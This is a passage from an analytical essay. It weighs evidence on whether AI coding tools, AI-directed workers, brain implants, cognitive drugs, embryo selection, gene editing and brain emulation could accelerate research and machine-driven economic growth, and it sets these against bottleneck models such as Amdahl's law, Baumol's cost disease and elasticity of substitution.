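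METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect (the ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits). METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand.

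When developers keep tasks out of an experiment, the results can miss a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI cuts three of them to one hour but doesn't help with the rest. AI would save her 27% of her time, but if she keeps those three tasks out, the experiment will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding up developers more by early 2026 than a year before, though it is unclear how much more.

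*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It followed 802 developers at one software firm, whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The firm measured output in pull requests, sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and add to the product. The average developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

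Not all of this increase came from AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and with colleagues' output in the same month. Their main estimate was that developers produced 1.46 times as many pull requests with AI. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although the researchers argue these methods understate an effect that grows with experience. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising over the following months, which fits Engelbart's view that a tool is worth little without training and new methods.

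The developers don't seem to have been gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features rose faster than the total. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. AI had a much larger effect in projects begun since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, which could be due to chance). This may also help explain METR's first result, since its developers worked on mature projects averaging over a million lines of code.

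The evidence on who benefits is mixed. In He and colleagues' study, junior and senior engineers gained by similar proportions. Simone Daniotti and colleagues found that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024 and that all of the gain went to experienced users, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. That pattern would help the feedback loop more, because experienced engineers make most of the difficult design decisions.

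### More code, but not much more software

More pull requests don't necessarily mean better or more useful products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI from the first line of code to the finished program. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person in the same week a year earlier.

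They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and return the result. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
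| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but published only 30% more software. Even that 30% may overstate the benefit to users. The number of new apps rose on most of the four large marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them, and a growing share had hardly any users.

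Part of the gap arises because lines of code are a poor measure of work. AI often writes ten lines where a person would write three. The researchers' main explanation is that people still have to check the code, fit it together and decide when it is ready. In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage supplies with human effort, and their results fit an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for that effort. If the previous stage supplies $A$ times as much as before and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage changes by a factor of

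$$\left[\theta A^{-3} + (1-\theta)\right]^{-1/3}$$

where $\theta$ measures how much the stage depends on what it receives. If $\theta$ is one half, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%. An unlimited supply of code also raises it by 26%. A modest improvement in checking could therefore be worth more than a huge improvement in writing.

But people can change how they spend their time. If a developer who used to spend half her day writing code now spends all of it checking code, the human effort that goes into checking doubles. With unlimited code, output then rises about 2.5-fold. Demirer and colleagues leave this out of their basic calculation because the full problem is hard to solve, so the 26% ceiling is too low for a team that can reorganise. They also inferred the 0.25 figure from the pattern in the table, which other causes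 could produce too. For example, programmers may have written the most useful programs first, or the newest agents may not have had time to affect finished products.

The software firm's records show the shortage of human attention directly. According to He and colleagues, pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss slow damage such as code that nobody understands. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined at least 54,000 pull requests per quarter, also found that people wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, even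 on code with no sign of AI use.

Chip designers face the same problem, but their mistakes are more expensive because a faulty chip is harder to recall than a faulty app. If AI becomes as good at checking as it is at writing, the gap between activity and results should shrink. The person using the AI would also have less to do, and the process would move towards AI doing research without people.

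The 30% rise in releases gives a rough idea of how much augmentation adds to the larger loop. The tools arrived over about four years, so finished output per adopter rose by about 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies that research productivity across the whole economy falls by about 5% a year. If every researcher gained as much as these programmers, and kept gaining at that rate, better tools could slightly more than offset the growing difficulty of research. That would do more to keep progress steady than to accelerate it. Other fields will probably gain less for now, because AI is more advanced in software than anywhere else. But the 7% figure averages over weak early tools and much better recent ones, so the current rate could be higher.

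### Workers who take directions from AI

AI could also help people to build things. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage before robots are good enough, in which AI does the planning and people supply the hands. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI could watch what they were doing and advise them in real time. AI would also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. The authors estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold:

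- Workers would become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Organisations would become about three times as productive, because the top firms are about that far above the average.
- There would be about twice as many manual workers, because AI would have taken over office work.

Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to 10. They call the figures uncertain and add that the change would depend on regulation and how well people adapted.

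The three factors overlap. Top firms do well partly because they hire better workers and own better machines, so multiplying the gap between firms by the gap between workers counts some of the advantage twice. AI advice also can't supply the machines. The economist Chad Syverson estimated that American factories near the top of their industry (the 90th percentile) produce about twice as much from the same labour, machines and materials as those near the bottom (the 10th). If a typical factory is midway between them in proportional terms, catching up with the top would raise its output by about 40%, far short of tripling it.

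The larger workforce would also have to share the existing machines. If workers were twice as productive and twice as numerous, the effective amount of labour would quadruple. With people doing 65% of the work of production, as in the earlier equations, output would rise only about 2.5-fold (4 to the power of 0.65). Multiplying that by Davidson and Hadshar's factor of three for better organisation gives 7.4, while multiplying it by 1.4 instead gives 3.5. A gain of three to seven times therefore seems easier to defend than ten. Some factories could do better by using the extra people to run the same machines at night, and AI might also find methods that no firm uses today.

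There is little direct evidence for the first factor. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose software suggested replies based partly on what the best workers did. With the software, workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and beginners gained the most. That is well short of a doubling, although the software was an early version. Suggestions are also better at passing on knowledge than strength or dexterity. On an assembly line, a faster worker still has to wait for the next part.

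This gain would happen only once, because office workers can change jobs once and people can work only so fast. Even a tenfold rise is just over three doublings, and a 3.5-fold rise is fewer than two. But millions of better-directed workers could help to build the first robot factories sooner, which would shorten the slow first doubling in Binder's model. They might not accept having a camera record every movement, though.

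### Connecting brains to computers

Engelbart observed in 1962 that people affect the world only through limited "motor channels", such as the hands and the voice. A brain-computer interface would bypass them. Electrodes pick up the activity of nerve cells, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movements or words. Such an implant is partly an enhancement, since it sits inside the body, but its purpose is to connect a person to an outside machine.

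The people in current trials have severe paralysis or have lost their speech, and they can benefit greatly. In January 2026 the American company Neuralink reported 21 participants in its trials, up from 12 people with implants the previous September. Its rival Synchron threads electrodes into a blood vessel beside the brain, which avoids opening the skull but picks up a weaker signal. Another American company, Paradromics, received permission in late 2025 to test an implant for restoring speech.

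Researchers often measure the speed of these devices in bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so picking the right square from a grid of 1,024 conveys ten bits. Neuralink says that its first participant reached 8 bits per second when moving a cursor by thought, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. Many of the implant's threads had slipped out of his brain by then, but the company had improved its software to compensate.

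Speech is harder to compare because English is predictable, so many letters add almost no information. A common estimate is about one bit per letter. The table applies this estimate to two speech implants and to ordinary ways of communicating, assuming five letters per word and ignoring errors.

| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, University of California, Davis (2024) | 32 | 3 |
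| Implant, Stanford University (2023) | 62 | 5 |
| Very fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 20 |

The Stanford implant had an error rate of about one word in four with a large vocabulary. The one at Davis was slower but 97.5% accurate, and its user, a man with motor neurone disease, has used it to talk with his family and colleagues. The implants are still slower than a healthy voice, but they have improved quickly, and a future one might be as fast.

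Implants may never let people communicate much faster than a healthy voice does, because the limit may be how fast people think rather than the connection. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology collected measurements of how fast people do things such as typing, solving puzzle cubes and playing video games. Nearly all came out at around 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion bits per second. They conclude that thinking itself is this slow. If they are right, a person with a perfect implant would send information to a computer no faster than by talking to it.

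Their figure depends on what counts as information. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speakers of each conveyed about 39 bits per second. This figure is higher largely because they subtracted less for how predictable a sentence is. Measurements of behaviour could also miss thoughts that people can't easily put into words or actions. An architect might picture a whole room at once and need an hour to draw it. An implant that could read the picture directly would save most of that hour if the picture in her head were as complete as it felt, which nobody has shown.

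For most engineers, a faster connection would save little time anyway. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines of 40 characters a day and types at an ordinary 40 words a minute. The typing takes 20 minutes, so an instant connection would save about 4% of an eight-hour day. It would save even less if AI wrote the code. The reviewers at the software firm lacked time to understand what they were reading, and sending commands faster would not have helped with that.

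To help them, an implant would have to put knowledge into the brain, which is much harder than reading signals out. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported placing 96 electrodes in the visual part of a blind woman's brain. Stimulating the electrodes made her see spots of light, and with practice she could recognise some letters.

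## Changing people biologically

An implant would help an engineer who is already at work, but most biological ways of making people more capable act more slowly, and the most powerful would work only on people not yet born. Bostrom and Sandberg observe in *Cognitive Enhancement* that computing has so far done far more than biology to improve how well people process information.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity falls by about 5% a year, so a biological treatment that gave every researcher a one-time 5% gain in productivity would offset roughly one year of the decline.

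### Drugs and better health

Drugs have the shortest delay because they work within hours. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) and modafinil keep people alert by acting on dopamine and other chemicals that carry signals between brain cells. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials in healthy adults and found that methylphenidate improved test performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. On the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, those gains would be about three and two points. They last only until the drug wears off.

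The drugs may help even less with difficult problems, which resemble machine design more than tests of attention do. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people these three drugs or a placebo, then asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. People on the drugs worked longer and tried more combinations, but they chose less carefully and were no more likely to find the best answer.

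Better health in childhood has had much larger effects. James Feyrer and colleagues estimate that adding iodine to American salt in the 1920s raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population with the least iodine, and by about 3.5 points on average. *SRG 4*, the notes of a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes one participant's rough estimate that falling exposure to lead raised American teenagers' IQ by perhaps five points between the late 1970s and early 1990s. But these gains come from removing harm, so they are largest where children still lack iodine or are exposed to lead.

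According to the notes, average IQ scores also rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Economic growth in the richest countries did not speed up. Part of the rise may reflect familiarity with the kind of puzzle the tests use, and growth might have slowed without the rise. Even so, this is some evidence that a moderate rise in average ability does not set off a runaway loop.

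### Longer working lives

A researcher who starts work at 28 and retires at 65 has a 37-year career. If better health allowed everyone to work until 75, the number of active researchers would eventually rise by 27%, enough to offset about four and a half years of falling research productivity.

Medicine has added working years slowly. From 1840 to 2000, life expectancy in the longest-lived country rose by about 2.5 years per decade, and much of the early rise came from fewer deaths in childhood. Even if the whole increase had gone into longer careers, it would have added only about 0.7% a year to the number of researchers. A drug that slowed ageing might do better. Rapamycin has lengthened the median life of laboratory mice by up to about a quarter, but nobody has shown that it or any other drug slows ageing enough to lengthen human life, and a direct test would take decades.

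Extra years would be worth more if training keeps getting longer. The economist Benjamin Jones found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their main contribution rose by about six years over the twentieth century, mostly because they started later. But long careers can keep newcomers out. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied fields in which a leading scientist had died early and found that outsiders then published more, and that an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

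### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a clinic can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. Thousands of genetic variants affect a trait such as height or intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. A polygenic score adds them up, weighting each by how strongly it was associated with the trait in a study of many adults. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

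If the score has a correlation of $r$ with IQ, the best-scoring of $n$ embryos should exceed the average embryo by

$$\text{gain} = \frac{15\,r\,m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and the $\sqrt{2}$ appears because siblings differ less genetically than strangers do. The last term, $m_n$, is how far the highest of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. The gain rises slowly because a new embryo adds to it only if it is better than all the earlier ones. The eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of that and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the new best is usually only slightly better than the old one.

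In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated how much embryo selection might raise IQ, given an excellent genetic predictor. They assumed that the relevant genetic differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, which gives a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos and about 24 from choosing the best of a thousand. They expected selection by itself to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

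Real scores were far weaker. In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) simulated embryos by recombining the DNA of real adults. Their score explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Choosing by it gained about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos, a typical number from one round of IVF, and three points with ten. They estimated that 1,000 embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten, using an approximate formula. The exact formula gives 2.1 times, which is still a small increase for a hundred times as many embryos.

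Any one family also cannot count on the average gain. Karavani and colleagues found that, in real families with up to 20 children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest only a quarter of the time. Even a score that captured every genetic influence on IQ would predict a child's IQ only to within 13 to 19 points either way.

### What the companies claim

Several American companies now sell such scores. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that one of them, Herasight, screens embryos for health risks, height, longevity and IQ. In November 2026 its competitor Nucleus Genomics was advertising a 14.3-point difference in predicted IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*.

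That seems to be the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten embryos, which would explain why it sounds like more than Shulman and Bostrom's ceiling. Without the test, parents would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the benefit is about half the gap, or seven points. *How to Make Superbabies*, a proponent's account, similarly puts the gain from an early service at three to seven points.

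Herasight's scientists have published the best evidence that such gains are possible. They compared about 4,600 pairs of adult siblings, which removes most of the influence of family background, and found a correlation of 0.36 between the company's score and a short reasoning test. Correcting for the test's unreliability raised the correlation to about 0.45. The company has not disclosed exactly how it builds the score, so outsiders cannot check that figure.

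*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, uses sibling data to argue that even an ideal score of this kind could explain only 14% of the variation in IQ within families. Choosing among ten embryos would then add about six points, less than the typical eight-point difference between two tests of the same person a month apart. Herasight's correlation gives a gain of 5.8 points before correction for test error, just under the critic's ceiling, and that correction accounts for most of the difference between the company's estimate and the critic's.

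The table applies the formula to each of these estimates.

| Score | Source of the estimate | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public score in 2019 | Karavani and colleagues | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Critic's ceiling | *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| Company's score, corrected for test error | Herasight | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 | 15.4 |
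| Near-perfect prediction | Shulman and Bostrom | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

Actual patients would gain less. The best embryo may not survive freezing, may fail to implant or may miscarry, and many patients have only one or two healthy embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, finds that these losses cut the expected gain from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7. A score as accurate as Herasight's would raise that to perhaps 1 to 1.7 points. Nobody can yet compare these predictions with adults' results, because the first child from a polygenically screened embryo was born in 2020.

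The effect on research also depends on how many parents take part. IVF accounts for fewer than 3% of American births. If all those children gained five IQ points, the average for their generation would rise by less than 0.15 points. The effect on rare abilities would be larger, because a five-point gain makes an IQ above 145 about 2.8 times as likely. There would be roughly 5% more people above that level, enough to offset about a year of decline in research productivity. If every family used IVF and gained five points, there would be 2.8 times as many. That would offset about 20 years of decline, even on the generous assumption that research depends entirely on these people, but the benefit would take about 25 years to arrive.

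### Many generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom also describe a far more powerful method, iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos and choose again. Each round might take six months or less, so ten generations could pass in five years. They estimate that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by up to 65 points, and ten rounds by up to 130.

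These are extrapolations far beyond the data. Researchers estimate polygenic scores from ordinary people, and nobody knows whether the effects of so many variants would still add up in a combination that has never existed. Inbreeding is another danger unless the laboratory starts with many donors, but using many donors would make the children less closely related to the parents who raised them.

The method also depends on making healthy human eggs or sperm from stem cells. Biologists have made mouse eggs and sperm this way, but not human ones. In 2025 a group at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs by a different method, using the DNA of skin cells. Fewer than one in ten of the eggs developed into early embryos after fertilisation, and all the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. *Iterated embryo selection* reports a median forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that the first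 baby from stem-cell eggs or sperm would be born by 2033. Safe repeated selection would come later.

### Editing genes

Gene editing could add variants that neither parent has. In the best-known method, CRISPR, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and as the cell repairs the cut, it disables the gene or copies in a new sequence. Newer versions change single letters without cutting both strands.

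Doctors already edit genes in patients' own cells. British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare liver disease using an edit designed for him alone. Each of these treatments deals with one gene with a large effect, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of variants with small effects. A polygenic score can work well without showing which variants cause those effects, because a harmless variant often lies next to the one that matters. Either variant can help in choosing an embryo, but an edit would have to change the causal one.

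*Embryo editing* estimates from a 2015 study that 15 edits might add about six IQ points and 30 edits about 14. These estimates are probably too high, because the variants with the largest apparent effects in a small study rank there partly by luck, and their true effects are usually smaller. Every edit also adds risk. In 2020 Michael Zuccaro and colleagues found that after CRISPR cut the DNA of human embryos, about half the cuts were never repaired, and some embryos lost much or all of a chromosome.

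Some enthusiasts have proposed editing genes in the adult brain, which would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. The tools would have to reach billions of brain cells safely and make hundreds of changes in each. Many of the genetic variants may also act mainly while the brain is developing, in which case changing them later would achieve little.

### Law and consent

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications to do this. Still, an American start-up called Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million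 to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

Rules on selection vary more. British clinics may test embryos only for single-gene and chromosome disorders, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Polygenic scores and PGT-P*, so they cannot offer selection for intelligence. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* calls the American market dangerously underregulated and says the scores work poorly for people without European ancestry. That excludes most of the world's families for now. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, professional societies have warned that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use.

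*Iterated embryo selection* reports surveys in which only 13% to 28% of the public approved of choosing embryos for intelligence. Opinion could change, as it did with IVF, which was unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 but quickly gained approval afterwards. Fairness may remain a problem for longer. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) notes that some families are already paying for a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. D'Agostino also sees embryo editing as tightening a feedback loop between culture and biology.

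Consent affects the speed of enhancement most directly. Adults can volunteer for a drug trial and leave if it harms them, but an embryo cannot, and a mistake in its genes may pass to its future children. Careful researchers would therefore want to see how the first children turned out before enhancing many more, which would allow only one trial per generation for traits that matter in adult life.

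### Twenty-five years behind the machines

A child born from an embryo selected today might begin useful research in about 25 years. If the number of machines doubles every $T$ years, it will have grown by a factor of $2^{25/T}$ by then.

| Doubling time of machines | Growth while the child grows up |
|---|---|
| 8 years, about the rate for industrial robots in 2025 | 9-fold |
| 4 years | 76-fold |
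| 2 years | 5,800-fold |
| 1 year, close to Binder's main estimate | 34 million-fold |

If the industry doubled in size every two years, the new researcher would join one 5,800 times as large as her parents knew. It could hardly have grown that much while still relying on human designers, so she would probably arrive too late to affect its growth.

If enhancement doubled what each generation of researchers could achieve, which is more than any existing method offers, it would add about 2.8% a year to research capacity. Machines that double every two years grow by 41% a year. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion restated Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person" in place of the machine, and asked whether it still worked. It works as well as the original, but each round takes a generation, so four rounds would take a century.

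Biological enhancement could therefore matter to the circle only if the links through machines were slow. In that case 2.8% a year would be a lot, because it would offset about half the rate at which research gets harder. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a post from a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argues that in such a world iterated selection might be one of only two technologies, along with brain emulation, that could make people intelligent enough to change the odds of solving AI safety before AGI arrives. MIRI could not say whether the odds would improve. More intelligent people might be wiser, but they might also speed up AGI more than safety research, because work on AGI is easier to divide among many people.

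Governments could also slow the machine links. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, now wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI and has argued for making people more intelligent in the meantime. This is the most coherent case for giving biological enhancement a large role, but it requires the halt to last for decades.

### People as software

Brain emulation would remove the generational delay by making a working copy of a person's brain in a computer. Technicians would scan the brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, and a program would calculate how the cells affect one another. If the copy thought and behaved like the original, factories could in effect manufacture people by building more computers.

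Robin Hanson worked out the economics of brain emulation in *The Age of Em* (2016). Training a new engineer takes decades, but copying an emulated one would require only a computer to run the copy. Employers would make many copies of the few hundred most productive people, and competition among the copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of running them. Labour would then grow as fast as the supply of computers, so a shortage of people would no longer limit economic growth. Emulations could also run faster than brains. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation could gain 25 years of experience in about nine days.

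Hanson expects such an economy to double about every month. He bases this partly on two jumps he sees in economic history. Farming shortened the doubling time about 280-fold, and industry shortened it about 60-fold. A third jump of similar size would cut today's doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months, but two earlier jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third. The number of workers could also grow no faster than the factories and power stations that supplied their computers, and Binder estimates that those would take closer to a year to double with present methods. The argument about wages and copying is much stronger than the case for the one-month figure, and it applies equally to AGI.

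Brain mapping is still a long way from this. Biologists published the wiring of a tiny worm's 302 nerve cells in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 nerve cells and 50 million connections. Two other groups have each mapped about a cubic millimetre of brain, one from a mouse and one from a person. The data from the human sample took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole human brain is more than a million times the size of that sample.

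The largest complete map grew about 460-fold in the 38 years between the worm and fly maps, doubling roughly every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, which is another 19 doublings, so at that pace a complete map would take about 80 more years. Two maps are a weak basis for a trend, and a human map could come much sooner because AI has greatly reduced the work of tracing cells through the images.

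A map also falls short of an emulation because it shows which cells connect, but gives only indirect evidence of how strongly, and little about how the connections change as an animal learns. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from the fly map that correctly predicted which cells respond to sugar and trigger feeding. That is encouraging, but a copy of an engineer would also have to remember her training and learn from new work. The worm's wiring diagram has been available for nearly forty years, and nobody has yet produced a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

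Present scanning methods require cutting the brain into thin slices, so the first people to be emulated would have to be dead or willing to die. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a copy could own property, refuse work or object to being switched off. If copies had the same rights as other people, employers could not simply create and delete them as demand changed, and the economy Hanson describes would grow more slowly.

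## Steps that cannot be sped up

Growing up takes about as long today as it did before computers. A process that contains a step like that gains less and less from improvements to its other steps.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 5 of them go on a step nobody can shorten. If engineers make the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days, so it goes 6.9 times as fast. If they make the rest a hundred times as fast, it takes just under 6 days. Even if the rest took no time, the project would take 5 days, so it can go at most 20 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

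The limit applies when every project has to include the slow step. An economy is less constrained, because firms can change how they make things and customers can buy something else. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or product can replace another.

### More machines for the same number of people

Suppose wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of machines. If firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is 2. Economists often describe output with the formula

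$$Y = \left[aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $K$ is machines, $L$ is human work, $a$ is the machines' initial share of income and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. The table starts from an output of 1, with $a$ at 0.35, and adds machines while human work stays fixed.

| Number of machines | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
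| 10 times as many | 1.46 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 times as many | 1.53 | 5.0 | 17 |
| 1,000 times as many | 1.54 | 11 | 137 |
| Unlimited | 1.54 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is 0.5, people become the bottleneck almost at once, and increasing the number of machines from ten times to a thousand times its starting level adds only 5% to output. With an elasticity of 1, output keeps rising, but each tenfold increase in machines only a little more than doubles it. With an elasticity of 2, machines can replace people so easily that output eventually grows almost in proportion to the number of machines.

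Measurements don't show which case applies. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a review of American estimates that gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity. In the formula, the low end of that range caps output at 1.4 times its starting level, and the high end caps it at 18 times. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) gives an estimate close to 1 that can't be reliably distinguished from 1. If the elasticity is 1, there might be no ceiling.

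All these estimates also come from economies in which machines can't do most jobs. A robot that could do any job would be a near-perfect substitute for a worker, whatever the elasticity was before. So it is often more useful to ask which tasks machines can do, and what happens to the others.

### Cost disease and weak links

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often lose share of the economy to those that improve slowly. In a simple example, half of an economy's workers make furniture, the other half are nurses, and people always want furniture and nursing in the same proportion. If furniture-makers become 5% more productive every year and nurses don't, total output at first grows by 2.5% a year. After 47 years furniture-makers are about ten times as productive and furniture needs only 9% of the workforce, so the same 5% improvement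 raises total output by less than 0.5% a year.

Nursing gets steadily more expensive compared with furniture, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson found that uneven innovation has slowed American productivity growth. But Nordhaus estimates that the effect of changing consumption has been small so far, at around 0.1 percentage points a year.

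*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) combines Baumol's idea with automation. In its model, the economy needs every task on a fixed list. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the tasks that people do limit output. Automating another task raises output because the people who did it can move to the remaining tasks. But as machines multiply, what they make gets cheaper, and its share of the economy tends to fall.

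These two effects can balance if engineers automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The economy then approaches full automation while growing at a steady rate. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of about 2% a year. This may be one reason two centuries of automation have not produced runaway growth.

The result depends on automation slowing down as the list of remaining tasks gets shorter. Suppose instead that engineers automate 1% of the *original* list each year and machines are unlimited. With the same elasticity, automating the first 1% raises output by 2%. Going from 10% of tasks left to 9% raises it by 23%, and going from 2% to 1% quadruples it. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that if full automation is possible, most of the growth would come near the end. Aghion and colleagues don't claim to know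 how fast the last tasks would be automated, and no one can tell from the historical record.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows how a loop could get past weak links. In its model, firms accumulate capital and also data that helps them automate. Either one alone gives only limited growth, but together they make output infinite in finite time, even if returns to data diminish steeply. As with the other models that diverge, the formula must fail before output becomes infinite.

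Cost disease also matters less to the loop of machines making machines than it does to GDP. Binder argues that physical production could keep doubling while human services became very expensive, because making a machine tool doesn't require a babysitter or a singer. He is right about services that people simply enjoy, but a slow service can still limit the loop if factories depend on it, as they do on safety inspections and medical care for the remaining workers.

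### Looking for signs of a singularity

Nordhaus asked what an economy approaching a singularity would look like, defining a singularity as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, the number of workers stays constant, the productivity of computers and other information capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable until it rises sharply after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year around the time capital owners receive 80% of all income.

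He then looked for six signs of this in American data up to the mid-2010s. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the data for three of them.

| Sign | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines substitute easily for people (elasticity above 1) | Unclear | Left out as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it has slowed since 1970 | Neutral |
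| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would not reach 80% until about 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | No | Left out because the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but a singularity is over 100 years away at this pace | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official statistics are missing a surge in productivity | No | Left out for lack of regular data |

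The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators and finds strong evidence of a transformation in two, mild evidence in four and no evidence either way in six, but no decisive evidence. The "strong" rating is weaker than it sounds, because an indicator only has to be unusually high compared with what would be expected if it had stayed level since 2010. A slow trend that began before modern AI can therefore qualify, as the trend in capital's share does.

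Two of the neutral indicators are directly relevant to machines making machines. They measure the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that production could reproduce itself without labour. The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share for any industry is flat and below its level earlier this century.

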